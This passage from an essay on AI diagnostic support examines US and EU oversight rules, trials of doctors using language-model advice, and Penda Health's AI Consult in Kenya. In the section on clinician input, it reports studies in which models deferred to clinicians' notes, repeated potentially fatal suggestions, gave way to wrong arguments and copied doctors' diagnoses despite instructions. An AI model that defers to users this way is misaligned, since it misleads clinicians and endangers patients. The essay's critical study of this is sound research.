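Suppose a three-year-old with known asthma arrives at a clinic with a cough. The record contains the child's age, the parent's account, one temperature, one oxygen reading and the doctor's note of crackles. A program lists asthma, a viral infection and pneumonia as possible diagnoses, and shows the guideline passages and findings behind each. The developer then adds a function that predicts whether the child will deteriorate within six hours.

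| Criterion | Suggesting diagnoses | Predicting deterioration within six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Meets it, with typed findings and single readings | Fails if it uses hourly readings; probably meets it with one set of vital signs |
| 2. Medical information | Meets it | Fails if it uses hourly readings; probably meets it with one set of vital signs |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Meets it with a list. A single diagnosis fails, but FDA won't enforce if no other is appropriate | Fails, because it gives a specific output |
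| 4. A basis the professional can review | Meets it if the developer shows the inputs, evidence and gaps | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

Software that makes this prediction is a device even if its explanation is excellent. FDA officials made the same distinction for adults in a March webinar. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) put a calculator for future heart problems within the lenient policy, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours fails criterion 4.

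FDA has not defined "time-critical", and 24 hours is only an example. FDA also counts as time-critical software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings, without giving a time period. The Hangzhou boy became severely ill over two days. A program that estimated a child's risk of severe pneumonia over the next 48 hours might or might not count as time-critical.

None of the criteria depends on the patient's age. FDA gives an example involving children, software that diagnoses meningitis from an analysis of spinal fluid. That software is a device because it analyses a signal, so it would be one for adults too. Age matters mainly under criterion 4, because developers should describe their data well enough for a doctor to judge whether it represents the patient. If the coughing-child program had been tested mostly on adults, it could arguably still qualify if the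 developer disclosed that. The doctor would then have to notice the disclosure and decide how much it mattered.

### Reviewing the reasons and examining the child

Criterion 4 concerns what the developer intends and provides. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation, but software doesn't lose its exemption if a doctor accepts the top diagnosis without opening the explanation. Only experiments can show how often doctors notice wrong advice.

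Even a careful review of the software's recommendation can reveal only errors such as misreading the record or matching it to the wrong guideline. It cannot reveal a crackle in the patient's lungs that nobody has heard.

FDA recommends that the software show which findings it used, which helps the doctor avoid counting them twice. It also recommends that the software flag missing information. A note that the record has no chest findings might well prompt the doctor to listen to the chest, but the software will flag the gap only if the developer made chest findings an expected input. The software also remains exempt if the doctor ignores the note.

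A language model may be particularly hard for a doctor to check because it can write a convincing justification that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. FDA's revised wording makes the explanation easier for developers to provide. They used to need a summary of the "logic or methods" behind a recommendation, and FDA now asks for the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods. The Polsinelli lawyers think this gives developers more ways to qualify. The change probably helps doctors too if it spares them pages of technical detail, but a doctor who reads a general description of how a model works will learn little about why it chose asthma for this child.

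### Too strict or too loose

FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the 2026 revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". FDA cites automation bias as its reason for keeping urgent software under regulation, and says this bias increases when people have too little time to consider other information.

Critics had attacked that reasoning as too strict well before the revision. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who was then the senior Republican on the Senate's health committee, wrote to FDA in April 2024 (Senate HELP Committee, *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support*, 2024). He argued that Congress had exempted software that supplements a clinician's care, and that FDA had expanded its authority without raising specific safety concerns. He asked what evidence on automation bias the agency had reviewed, and he worried about small practices that build their own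 tools. According to the Polsinelli lawyers, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb raised the concern that developers might deliberately limit what their products do to avoid regulation.

Cooley points out that FDA's guidance still cites only one article on automation bias, a 2004 paper from an aerospace engineering conference, which is thin support for a rule that affects every emergency department. The Copenhagen trial also complicates FDA's claim, because dispatchers there worked under severe time pressure and apparently tended to disregard the software's alerts. But the rule on urgent decisions can be justified without automation bias. Congress made the exemption depend on a professional being able to review the basis for a recommendation, and someone with thirty seconds can't do that. Cooley is right that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, which means the rule covers a lot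 of software, but this doesn't show that doctors have time to check it.

FDA's 2022 guidance gives one reason to think the agency is now too loose. In it, FDA warned that people are more likely to accept a single output as correct, without considering other information, than to accept one option from a list. FDA dropped that warning in 2026 without citing any evidence against it. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) notes that the revisions allow more products onto the market without FDA reviewing them first.

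FDA also hasn't explained how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. In one example, it accepts software that offers a single diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable" given the symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. For an asthmatic child with a night-time cough, pneumonia may look improbable because nobody has recorded the signs that would suggest it. The doctor examines the child partly to find out whether the alternatives are improbable, so software shouldn't decide that from an incomplete record.

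Covington reasonably argues that the old rule seemed to require a list even when only one option made sense, and a list padded with treatments no doctor would choose doesn't encourage anyone to think. The revision would still be safer if the FDA accepted a single diagnosis only when the record included the examination findings needed to rule out the serious alternatives.

### Human oversight in the EU

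The European Union treats oversight as a duty under regulation rather than a ground for exemption from it. The current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output, which the Act calls automation bias.

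Most AI decision support counts as high-risk in the EU because device law there already requires an outside body to assess it, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The program that lists diagnoses for the coughing child could therefore be exempt in the US but subject to oversight requirements in Europe. Article 14 has no separate category for urgent decisions, but it requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

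A doctor can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong diagnosis, so awareness alone offers modest protection. Regulators may also struggle to check whether a developer has achieved that awareness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias, as an open problem. Both Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the US criteria can be satisfied without anyone examining the patient.

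These duties won't apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, because an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Until then, EU device law continues to govern medical software. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission may also limit the Act's application where device law has equivalent requirements for AI.

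The duties could change again before 2028. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, but neither proposal is law yet.

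## Experiments with right and wrong AI advice

The FDA's exemption and the medical associations' rules both depend on doctors noticing when AI advice is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly with vignettes, which are written cases that give a patient's history, examination findings and test results. Doctors work through the cases with or without AI, and experts usually mark the answers. Researchers can plant errors in the AI's advice in these cases, which would be unethical with real patients.

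### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered each question alone and then saw an answer from CORA. This system uses a language model (Llama-4 Scout) to answer from guidelines and textbooks, and cites the passages it used. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

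The doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, and only one of the 46 doctors did worse overall. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice.

When a doctor and CORA disagreed, the outcome depended heavily on the citations:

| | Doctor thought a citation supported CORA | Doctor thought none did |
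|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors were right to give citations some weight. On the 192 questions that three doctors each rated, CORA was correct 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation, and 66% of the time otherwise. These figures give a supporting citation a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 for CORA being right, which is as weak as low oxygen saturation was as a sign of pneumonia in Nepal. The doctors seem to have treated it as much stronger evidence, but a passage can discuss the right disease without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

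The 35% comes from only 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't vary the citations, so harder questions might have both produced more convincing passages and made doctors less confident. If the pattern holds up, it matters beyond dermatology, because FDA's fourth criterion and the AMA's planned standards both encourage developers to show the evidence behind an output.

### Planted errors and trained doctors

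Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. Their 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

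Doctors whose recommendations were unaltered scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). That is an average over all six cases, so the effect on the three cases with errors was presumably about twice as large. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

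The trial shows that training did not make these doctors immune to flawed AI advice. It can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because both groups had AI. The flawed advice was wrong in half the cases, far more often than doctors should encounter in normal use, so the 14 points don't measure the harm that automation bias does in practice.

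Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

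This is one of the few safeguards that a randomised trial has tested on doctors, and it worked. But the researchers had inserted the errors, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. Models may share their natural errors, especially if the case description lacks a finding that all of them need. If three models receive only a cough and a history of asthma as input, all three could give "asthma" a green light.

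### Explanations that didn't undo the harm

Before chatbots were used in these trials, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help doctors detect a faulty model. The study used nine vignettes of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Clinicians estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two of the vignettes came without AI to provide a baseline.

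Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With the biased model, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them. This difference was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

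According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians had enough information to reject the advice but often didn't. This raises a problem for FDA's fourth criterion, because being able to review the basis for a recommendation evidently doesn't ensure that clinicians reject bad advice.

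Explanations may not add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and only to 88.5% when the researchers added explanations. Written explanations could be riskier than highlighted images because they are so fluent. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

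### AI before or after the doctor's own answer

Access to a good model doesn't guarantee better answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose up to six vignettes using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

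Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons why the doctors gained so little, including poor prompting and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Sánchez notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

The group's next trial was about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 doctors worked through five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. The trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, reports that doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. So the disappointing result for diagnosis doesn't extend to every kind of clinical decision.

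In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the six diagnostic vignettes to test a version of GPT-4 set up to work alongside a doctor. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to two groups. Doctors in the first group pasted the case into the AI, read its list of diagnoses and next steps, and then gave their own answers. Doctors in the second group answered first using conventional resources, pasted in the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers. The AI could also produce a table showing where its reasoning agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, with a critique of each diagnosis.

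| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before answering | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI afterwards, so their gain is measured within the same people, before and after. The 3-point gap between the two arrangements could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

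Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This was a secondary result from a trial its authors call exploratory, but it goes against the common advice to think through a case before asking the AI.

AI advice also made some answers worse. Among doctors who answered before consulting the AI, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Nearly all the drops were one point out of four. Everett and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the worse answers would have hurt a patient.

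The AI was meant to give an independent opinion and was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers often influenced its list. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. About 97% of the doctors said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list, though some were gaining confidence from diagnoses the AI had taken from them.

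### How a doctor's opinion changes the AI's answer

In March 2026, Lopez, Everett and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, measured this effect in newer models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, with no doctors taking part. Each model answered from the case alone, and then again after receiving a simulated clinician's notes. Expert notes listed the correct diagnosis among others. Misleading notes left it out and proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly choose, some of them harmful. The models still had instructions to do their own analysis.

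With the expert's notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain must come from copying, since the notes contained the answer. With misleading notes, they listed it 5.4 points less often on average, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting did not fall.

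The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians had rated each misleading next step by how badly it could hurt a patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues found two fairly easy ways to reduce the problem. One was to add a sentence to the notes in which the clinician says they are not confident. In the three models they tried, this recovered most or all of the lost accuracy while keeping the benefit of expert notes, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous suggestions. The other was to run the case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. Averaged over all the models, this cut the repetition rate for potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%, but it also removed some helpful suggestions.

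They also tested what happens when a clinician disputes the model's answer. A doctor will probably feel vindicated if the model then changes its answer to agree. The last column below, calculated from the test results, shows how far that feeling is justified by giving the likelihood ratio for the doctor being right after such a change.

| Model | Gave way when the doctor was right | Gave way when the doctor was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
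|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 12% | 7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 4 |

GPT-4o's agreement after an argument was therefore no evidence that the doctor was right. GPT-5's agreement was some evidence, but GPT-5 also stuck to a wrong diagnosis about three times in four when the doctor had good arguments against it. Both models are now out of date, and a doctor using a current one would need the same figures for that model to know how much weight to give its agreement.

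### Examine first, and keep the diagnosis back

Everett's trial doesn't show that a doctor should consult the AI before examining the patient, even though its results seem to favour asking the AI first. Unlike the others, the doctors who answered first had committed to an opinion and shown it to the AI. If their results really were slightly worse, the cause could have been the AI copying their opinion rather than their having thought first.

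A doctor can avoid both problems by writing down a diagnosis, giving the AI only the findings, and comparing its diagnosis with their own. Neither group in Everett's trial had instructions to do this. Six doctors strayed from their instructions, some by pasting in the case without their answers, but they were too few to show whether this approach works better.

For models that readily conform, Lopez and colleagues similarly recommend getting the AI's own list of diagnoses before entering any human reasoning. This "model-first" advice concerns what the AI sees, so the doctor can still examine the patient first. With a coughing three-year-old, the doctor would listen to the chest, write down "probably pneumonia", and type in the history, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and crackles. The doctor would mention pneumonia only after the AI had answered.

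The AI's opinion isn't fully independent even when the doctor withholds the suspected diagnosis. A doctor who suspects asthma may listen more carefully for wheezing and record it more readily, just as the parents Li described picked out symptoms that fitted their suspicions. But the AI's opinion is still more independent than if the doctor types "asthma".

Examining the child before asking the AI seems the better default, since the AI needs the findings and the doctor can examine the child again after seeing the AI's list. Asking first is also defensible, because a list that includes pneumonia could remind a tired doctor to count breaths and check the oxygen level. But it could equally lead the doctor to check only for what is on the list. Vignettes can't show which effect is more likely because the doctors had no patient to examine.

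### A routine for consulting AI

Most of the advice to clinicians is to examine the patient and commit to a judgement, then consult the AI, look for contradictions, and examine again if the AI and the bedside findings disagree. Sánchez's calibrated reliance involves much the same steps. *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds questions to ask before trusting a tool, including which decision it is supposed to change and whether its developers studied patients like the one being examined.

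Researchers have tested parts of this routine but never the whole.

| Step | What the evidence covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Examine before consulting | No vignette trial included an examination | Advice only |
| Commit to a judgement first | Everett and colleagues: 82%, against 75% without AI and 85% when the AI went first | Tested on written cases, with no advantage over asking first |
| Give the AI findings without a diagnosis | Lopez and colleagues: misleading notes made most models less accurate | Tested on models, not on doctors |
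| Look for contradictions | Everett and colleagues provided a comparison of the doctor's and AI's reasoning | Tested only as part of a package |
| Heed a warning about a doubtful output | Qazi and colleagues: 7.6 points higher | Tested on written cases with planted errors |
| Re-examine when AI and bedside disagree | No trial | Advice only |

Doctors who committed to a judgement before consulting the AI didn't score higher than those who asked it first, but committing first is still worth doing because it leaves a record of what the doctor originally thought. Without that record, neither the doctor nor the hospital can tell later whether the AI changed the decision. The WMA's proposal to track how recommendations relate to final decisions would work much better with this record.

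Looking for contradictions means asking which findings the AI's diagnosis doesn't explain. If the AI suggests asthma, the doctor should ask what explains the crackles. Chanda and colleagues propose that software require an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. In their own trial, however, doctors had to judge every citation before they could revise, and they still gave up correct answers when a passage looked supportive.

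A doctor who listens to the same chest again, now expecting to hear wheezing, gathers little new evidence. A colleague who hasn't heard either opinion would be a better check, and a different kind of test, such as a chest X-ray, may be better still.

Under this routine, the doctor re-examines the patient only after disagreeing with the AI. If the doctor misses the crackles and enters a record without them, the AI will probably agree that the child has asthma, and nothing will prompt a second look. For a young child with a potentially serious illness, a planned re-examination after a few hours would provide that second look, regardless of the AI's output.

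The full routine takes time. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies that measured time and found no overall saving when clinicians worked with a language model. If a hospital introduces AI to see more patients per hour, its doctors are therefore unlikely to follow the full routine.

### Ignoring good advice

In Chanda and colleagues' trial, under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance, whereas the planted-error trials make automation bias look like the main danger. Doctors were wrong and CORA right in 171 decisions, and the doctors failed to switch to the right answer in 61 of them. They gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA was wrong and they had been right. If they had accepted every answer from CORA, they would have been right 87.5% of the time rather than 82.6%, and the argument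 for letting AI work alone starts from results like this.

Radiologists can lose all the benefit of AI by giving its output too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. They benefited most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and did worse when the AI was uncertain.

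Doctors can also trust the same AI both too much and too little. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians used a reasoning model, and 27% of the outputs they trusted were wrong, while 53% of those they distrusted were right. The outputs they distrusted were still wrong more often than the ones they trusted. Physicians made fewer of these errors of trust with an AI that used tools and let them check its steps.

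Which error does more harm depends on how often the advice is wrong. In Jabbour's figures, the standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the biased one lowered it by about 9, so clinicians would gain accuracy on average if fewer than about a third of their cases came with the biased advice. Current models are much better than the ones in these trials, which strengthens the case for taking their advice. But CORA and the doctors saw the same question, whereas at a bedside the AI may lack a finding that the doctor has. Always accepting its answer would then be a much worse policy.

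Averages also count all mistakes equally, although some are worse for a sick child than others. If the doctor thinks the child has asthma and an AI suggests pneumonia, taking the advice seriously may lead to an unnecessary X-ray. If the doctor suspects pneumonia and the AI suggests asthma, taking the advice may delay treatment by two days. It makes sense to accept advice that adds a check more readily than advice that removes one. Accepting every suggested check would lead to a great many X-rays, so the doctor still has to judge whether the AI's suggestion is plausible.

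### Cases that come with the examination done

In all the vignette trials, the doctors didn't have to examine anyone, and this limit matters more here than the age of the models. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial "assumed, not assessed" history-taking, physical examination and the choice of tests. Goh and colleagues replaced the name of a telltale skin sign with a description, "purple, red, lacy rash", so that the term wouldn't reveal the diagnosis. But the doctors still didn't have to undress the patient, notice the rash or describe it accurately.

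These trials can therefore show whether doctors reason better with AI once they have the findings, but not whether doctors with AI collect fewer findings, which is how consultation would turn into substitution. A doctor who listens to fewer chests because the software is usually right would score just as well on a vignette.

In Everett's trial, the AI described a patient as having a fever. A participating doctor objected because the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), and the AI accepted the correction. The doctor could catch the mistake only because someone had taken the patient's temperature and written it down.

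*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested AI in simulated consultations, which are somewhat closer to practice than written cases. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. This suggests the benefit extends beyond written cases. But a simulated patient can describe a cough without having any crackles for the doctor to hear, so this design still leaves out much of a physical examination.

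The other study measured whether doctors investigate less when they have AI. In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, physicians assessed 20 cases of wrist injury, and those with AI asked for an additional CT scan in 14% of cases, compared with 28% for those without. They also consulted a senior doctor less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Their diagnoses were no less accurate, so the scans they skipped may well have been unnecessary. A CT scan is not a physical examination, but the study shows that AI can change how much doctors investigate, as well as what they conclude. If AI also leads doctors to examine patients less, that could be harmless for a wrist injury but dangerous for a child with early pneumonia.

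Everett's trial was also poorly suited to judging the effect on children, because 68 of its 70 doctors were specialists in internal medicine, who treat adults. To find out whether AI leads doctors to examine children less, researchers would have to record which examinations doctors perform in working clinics, with and without the software, and follow the children long enough to see what the doctors missed.

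## AI consultation in working primary-care clinics

Researchers have come closest to such a comparison in Nairobi, where Penda Health runs a network of 16 primary-care clinics. Clinical officers see most patients. They train for three years, spend a fourth year as supervised interns, and then treat people of all ages, often without a senior colleague to ask. In 2025, about half of Penda's clinical officers began using AI Consult, software that checks their notes as they type.

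Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Vyonne Njeri, saw an infant who seemed to have a cold. A yellow box on her screen advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home.

In this case the AI output led to an examination instead of replacing one. The software had only a measured number, and Njeri had to listen to the chest to find out what it meant. But this is again a single case that a journalist chose.

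### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in detail. Clinicians using Penda's first version, in 2024, had to click a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Whenever the officer leaves one of these fields, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

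- **Green:** a tick appears, meaning no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up appears, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

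The officer still does the whole examination, and the software receives only what the officer records. But under the software's instructions, a missing examination is an error. In one of the examples given to GPT-4o, a four-year-old has a fever of 39°C and a severe headache, and the notes don't mention his neck. The correct response is a red alert to check for neck stiffness, a sign of meningitis. In another, a child has a cough and difficulty breathing but no recorded breathing rate, and the correct response is a red alert with advice to count the breaths and look for retractions and wheezing. Elsewhere, the instructions call for only a yellow alert when the breathing rate is missing. The Hangzhou mother's AI tool diagnosed asthma without any of these checks.

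In early tests, red alerts about incomplete histories appeared very often. Clinicians start to ignore alerts that are too frequent, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

GPT-4o also receives the officer's diagnosis before assessing it. This is a weakness, since Lopez and colleagues found that a clinician's mistaken notes easily steered the same model. A green tick should therefore reassure an officer only a little. Physicians who later reviewed the records found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was green, compared with 46% where it was red. For tests, they found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the alert's colour.

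### Fewer errors, judged from the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues reported 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups they list add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. The table covers the main period, which began in March. The percentages in the first two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

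| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

After adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, the reduction for tests could be due to chance, but the others held up.

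OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. The physicians who rated the visits did not know which clinicians had AI, which gives some protection against bias. But when two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, well below the 0.50 that Hooli and colleagues' examiners reached for wheezing. Such disagreement is more likely to hide a real benefit than to create a false one.

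### More examination or more writing

The physicians also found that the record lacked an examination of the relevant parts of the body in 45% of visits without AI and 34% of visits with it. This is encouraging, because the share should have been higher with AI if it had led officers to examine patients less.

But the officers may just have written down more of what they were already doing. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were about 600 characters long, compared with 490. Officers with AI also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. They could have used the extra time to examine the patient or to write notes. One clinician complained that the tool took a lot of time because it required adequate documentation of the history and examination.

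Korom and colleagues show six records as they stood before and after an alert. In response to the alerts, clinicians added a missed diagnosis, removed unsuitable medicines, ordered a swab and recorded how often a baby was passing loose stools. None added a finding from a physical examination, so Njeri's patient is still the only clear case in which an alert led to such a finding.

The notes are also imperfect evidence of what happened during the visit. In one example, an officer described a vomiting two-year-old as "not pale", but a blood test showed anaemia. The software gave a red alert because the diagnosis left out the anaemia, and the officer added it. The same note describes the child's throat as inflamed and then reports no inflammation. A 26-year-old's note lists almost the same normal findings in the same words. The officers may have examined both patients properly and used habitual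 phrases to record it, but a physician reading the notes cannot tell whether they did.

This kind of study also can't detect errors in the examination, because the reviewing physician works from the same recorded findings as GPT-4o. Prescriptions are firmer evidence that care changed, because they record what officers did. Physicians judged some of the medicines inappropriate in 52% of visits with AI and 59% of visits without it.

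### A trial that followed the patients

A randomised trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended. It tested AI Consult 2.0, which still ran on GPT-4o. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, and describe the tool as almost identical to the one in the earlier study. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool.

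The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, because an officer couldn't realistically switch between working with and without AI. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Its primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in. This is a better test than rating notes, because a child who gets worse at home counts as a failure even if the notes are good.

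Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the difference could be due to chance. The raw failure rate was higher with AI but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's.

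The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was ambitious for a tool that only comments on notes. They estimate that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

The earlier study found no clear difference in how patients fared either. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, but about 60% of patients didn't answer.

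In the trial, as in the earlier study, physicians preferred the AI group's records. Their odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The specific decisions that the researchers counted hardly changed, so University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* is only partly convincing when it presents the higher ratings as better decision-making. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, for instance, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with AI and 79% without. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, which left little time for extra examination.

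There are more hopeful explanations for the lack of effect on patients. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover even if the officer makes a mistake, so reducing mistakes may barely change a failure rate of 2%. Some officers in the trial's control group had probably also used AI Consult that spring, and may have kept the habits they learned from it.

### Results for children

Children made up 38% of the trial's patients, and 2,156 patients were under five. There was no sign that AI affected treatment failure differently in children and adults, but there were too few failures to rule out a difference. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, so it provides little evidence about the sickest children.

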